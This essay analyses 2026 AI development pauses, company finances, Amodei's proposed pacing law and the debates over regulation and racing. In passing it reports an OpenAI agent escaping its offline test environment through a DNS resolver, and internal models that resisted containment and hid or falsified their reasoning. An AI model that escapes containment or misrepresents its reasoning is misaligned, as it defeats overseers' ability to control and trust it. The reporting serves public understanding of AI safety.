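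In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. But he credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with shaping state laws. By July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision since February.

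### Money and the next model

In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that they faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. She also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

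Anthropic's November 2 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to bring in $895 billion. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done, it would need about two years.

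The company therefore depends on growth, and much of its growth depends on better models. Pausing training also would not cancel its contracts for computing power. These figures show that the company has an incentive to keep training, but it could still act against it.

On the morning Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next model, the company's shares rose about 8%, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before, but the rise suggests that shareholders did not see the delay as a disaster.

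### What experts expected from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, conducted in late 2025, about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their ratings. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

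Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts who rated it gave a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, the estimate fell to 7%.

The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count even if nobody died. The researchers also deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have imagined different measures. The fall to 7% means specialists think racing can be made much less dangerous, but it doesn't show which policy would do that.

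Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common answers. The survey is good evidence that people who study competition take it seriously as a risk, but it cannot show that competition shortened a particular test.

### Three delays

| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
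|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face breach, and signs of dangerous cyber ability in Astra | An agent's escape from a test environment | A decision to raise standards, without an incident |
| **Length** | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| **Cost, according to the company** | "Great cost and delays" to research, plus about 20% more computing for monitored work | No published figure | "Very substantial" in a close race |
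| **Who could verify it** | Staff with access to OpenAI's systems | Staff with access to OpenAI's systems | Anthropic's embedded evaluators, if given the records |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes several pauses in the company's work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the announcement.

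OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had committed in its framework to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The dates do not quite support treating the pause as an example of a safety framework working as intended. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the pause in late July, but OpenAI decided on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out critical ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The breach is the likelier reason that the pause began, though Astra may have prolonged it.

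OpenAI also delayed Astra's release, and told the White House it would, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had no earlier public release date, so outsiders could not tell how long the delay was.

The new monitoring may eventually delay OpenAI's work more than the pause did. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a task requires, a company with a fixed supply can do about 17% less of the monitored work, which is equivalent to losing two months a year. This estimate applies only to work that OpenAI monitors this way, and the company says the overhead varies a lot.

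On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that converts website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it closed the gap and tested its defences again. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries of its new offline environments.

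The second escape happened about a month after OpenAI announced its improved security. Hackers have long passed data through DNS, so a more thorough test in August could plausibly have found the gap. This is one of the clearer cases in which extra time might have helped, because the relevant test already existed. But no public record shows that OpenAI knew of the gap and restarted anyway, or that a launch date influenced the restart.

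Both pauses followed accidents. A company that carries on after its models have attacked someone else's network risks lawsuits, lost customers and government action, so pausing may also be the better commercial choice. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some delay after something has gone wrong, but they show less about whether it would do so beforehand.

### Six weeks before pretraining

Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy) and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei denies that an incident or a credible suspicion of one prompted the delay.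 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors. He believes leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's revenue was growing by 47% a quarter and the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower. That probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models.

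The delay may do much less to slow AI itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and apply what they learn to the later run. Lifland, who works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

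Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company can lose customers through a delay without postponing a dangerous capability by much. Postponing capabilities was also not the main purpose. The delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic's weights are harder to steal and its next model behaves better, but outsiders do not yet have evidence on either.

However, they can hope for better verification than usual. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could check whether a large training run had started. As a listed company, Anthropic also has legal reasons not to mislead investors about its plans.

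The delay complicates Anthropic's argument from February. The company had withdrawn its promise because rivals would not stop, but it then made a costly delay without waiting for them. However, Anthropic itself chose the length and the standard, whereas under the old policy a pause would have lasted until the company met requirements it had published in advance.

Some models are delayed for reasons other than caution. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its Behemoth model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August, the Financial Times reported that trouble with Huawei's chips had delayed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies are also more likely to announce the safety delays they make than the ones they reject, so three public examples cannot show how often companies choose to delay for safety.

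### Pressure from employees

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request for the means to slow down together fits the theory that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone. Many of the signatories probably had a financial interest in rapid growth, which makes the letter more persuasive. The letter is not evidence of what employees who didn't sign thought.

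*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes more serious doubts inside the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were hard to contain or control in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

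Like the Financial Times' sources in 2025, these people selected themselves, and "many" could mean dozens of employees or thousands. Their accounts are stronger evidence of a dispute than of how most employees see it.

If the companies are holding back their best models, the pressure to launch has not forced them to release those models to the public. One proposal in the debate is to keep future models for internal use, but most of the summer's incidents happened inside the companies, and an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Several employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

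### Amodei's proposed law

In September, Amodei had called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: that AI was speeding up its own development, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

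He also says that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous agents. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers could use a pause to study it. He believes that one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

In November he proposed five elements for a law, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

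1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by them, would have to test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the company to judge whether its safety practices were adequate and whether staff followed them. Bank supervision sometimes works in this way.
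4. **A speed limit.** A significantly stronger model could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government would be able to block internal training and use as well as public release, which would close a gap in current American law. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make secret or arbitrary decisions. He also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas.

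The waiting period is the newest idea. Suppose a company finishes a significantly stronger model every 75 days and immediately starts work on the next. The wait determines how long each new model can help build its successor:

| Waiting period | Days of help from the new model |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| 14 days | 61 |
| 60 days | 15 |
| 90 days | 0 |

The slowdown would be limited because researchers would still have the previous model during the wait and would lose only the new model's improvements over it. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. His group attaches wide uncertainty to both estimates.

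Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland predicts that if the wait stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. By that estimate, even this short wait would slow capabilities more than the six-week delay to one pretraining run.

He assumes in his estimates that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. But the proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company could avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count. Regulators would therefore need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, as they would for a limit on training loss.

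Sam Altman supported pacing AI development in September, accepting that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). On the day of Amodei's second essay, he called for limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures improved (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Neither chief executive wants development to stop. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

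### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This can happen without bad faith, because leading companies know the most about frontier models. Legislators will rely on them to define adequate testing, and the companies may sincerely recommend what they already do.

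Fixed compliance costs would favour large developers. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year for each developer would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Weaker competition would affect safety as well as prices, since a few protected companies could gain great power. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent this.

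The factual disagreement is over who would bear most of the burden. A law limited to the most capable models would exempt many start-ups, and a waiting period would hold back the leaders while others caught up. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face all the costs at once, perhaps before it had much revenue. Legislators could reduce that problem by paying for the tests with public money and letting people without ties to the leading companies write them.

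Another objection is that existing liability is enough. Mills reports that Trump and others who expect AI to be safe point to civil or criminal liability for companies whose products are unsafe. While the science of measuring AI risk is weak, this approach has an advantage over regulation, because companies liable for harm have a reason to look for dangers that regulators, who must choose their tests in advance, haven't thought of.

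However, as in the two-firm game, a company cannot pay more than it has, and the damage Amodei fears would exceed several years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Victims of a cyberattack might also struggle to prove that AI was involved. Negligence cases depend on what a reasonably careful company would have done, which is hard to establish when experts disagree about what testing is adequate.

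Amodei would keep liability and add regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as opposing any rule that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it had complied with AI law. Keeping liability would preserve the incentive to look for unknown dangers.

### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

Trump has refused to slow AI down. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote in September. If the first country to build much stronger AI gains a lasting military and economic advantage, an American slowdown could hand that advantage to China. China's systems might also have weaker safeguards, in which case the slowdown would have made the world less safe.

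Amodei estimates that American companies are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would cause a two-month delay, which would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The United States could stay ahead after one such delay, but probably not after a long series of them, unless China slowed down too or export controls on advanced chips held China back.

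The two sides disagree about the size of the lead, how decisive it is, and whether China would accept and keep an agreement. An early lead has not proved decisive in the chatbot market, but military uses could be different. Trump has not rejected every safety measure. Amodei notes that the White House has supported steps similar to embedded evaluators and has agreed on an incident hotline with China.

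### Restricting models or preparing for them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case against restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. Instead of restrictions, they favor strengthening society's ability to prevent harm and recover from it regardless of which model is involved, an approach they call resilience.

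A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish a salesperson from a thief. Email filters and bank fraud checks have more context, and they also work against models from companies that ignore the law. Restrictions fail once someone copies or independently builds a dangerous model, and they concentrate power among the few allowed to have one. Narayanan and Kapoor do support measures that help everyone learn about risks, such as incident reporting.

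The British finding that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's observed attacks supports their view, but the Astra models' success on Zero Energy counts against it. The two sides disagree about whether defenders can adapt as fast as models improve. Cybersecurity firms may be able to, while a small hospital with old software may take years. The two approaches are partly compatible, because even a short delay to the strongest models would be more valuable if defenders used it to prepare.

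### Whether extra time would be enough

Kokotajlo does not believe that AI can be scaled safely. He told Axios that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models, and that researchers who work on scaling "are doing something wrong". His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China proved determined to race anyway, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

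Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would require slowing down for many years, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. They agree that current methods are inadequate and differ mainly over how long it will take to develop better ones.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this. Researchers have made progress in monitoring models and training them to behave, but they do not know how much will carry over to systems more capable than people. Kokotajlo's view would look weaker if safety methods developed on one generation of models repeatedly worked on the next without major changes. More escapes from improved test environments would strengthen it.

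### Whether a good example slows the race

Anthropic's strategy rests on what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", the idea that a successful company with good safety practices can pressure others to copy them. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

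Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set an example from the front, which encourages others to race too. If its safety practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, rivals who copy everything it does will reach dangerous systems sooner and without adequate protection. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place. He worries a little that applicants may praise a practice to get a job, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

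The disagreement here is about what Anthropic's rivals would have done without it. They might have written safety frameworks later or not at all, but they might also have built their current models more slowly. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is good evidence that a successful launch can speed up a competitor. The spread of safety frameworks is reasonable evidence that companies copy precautions too, although public pressure and new laws also contributed. Researchers could compare how rivals' release dates and safety spending changed after each major Anthropic launch, but the companies publish too little about their original schedules and safety budgets.
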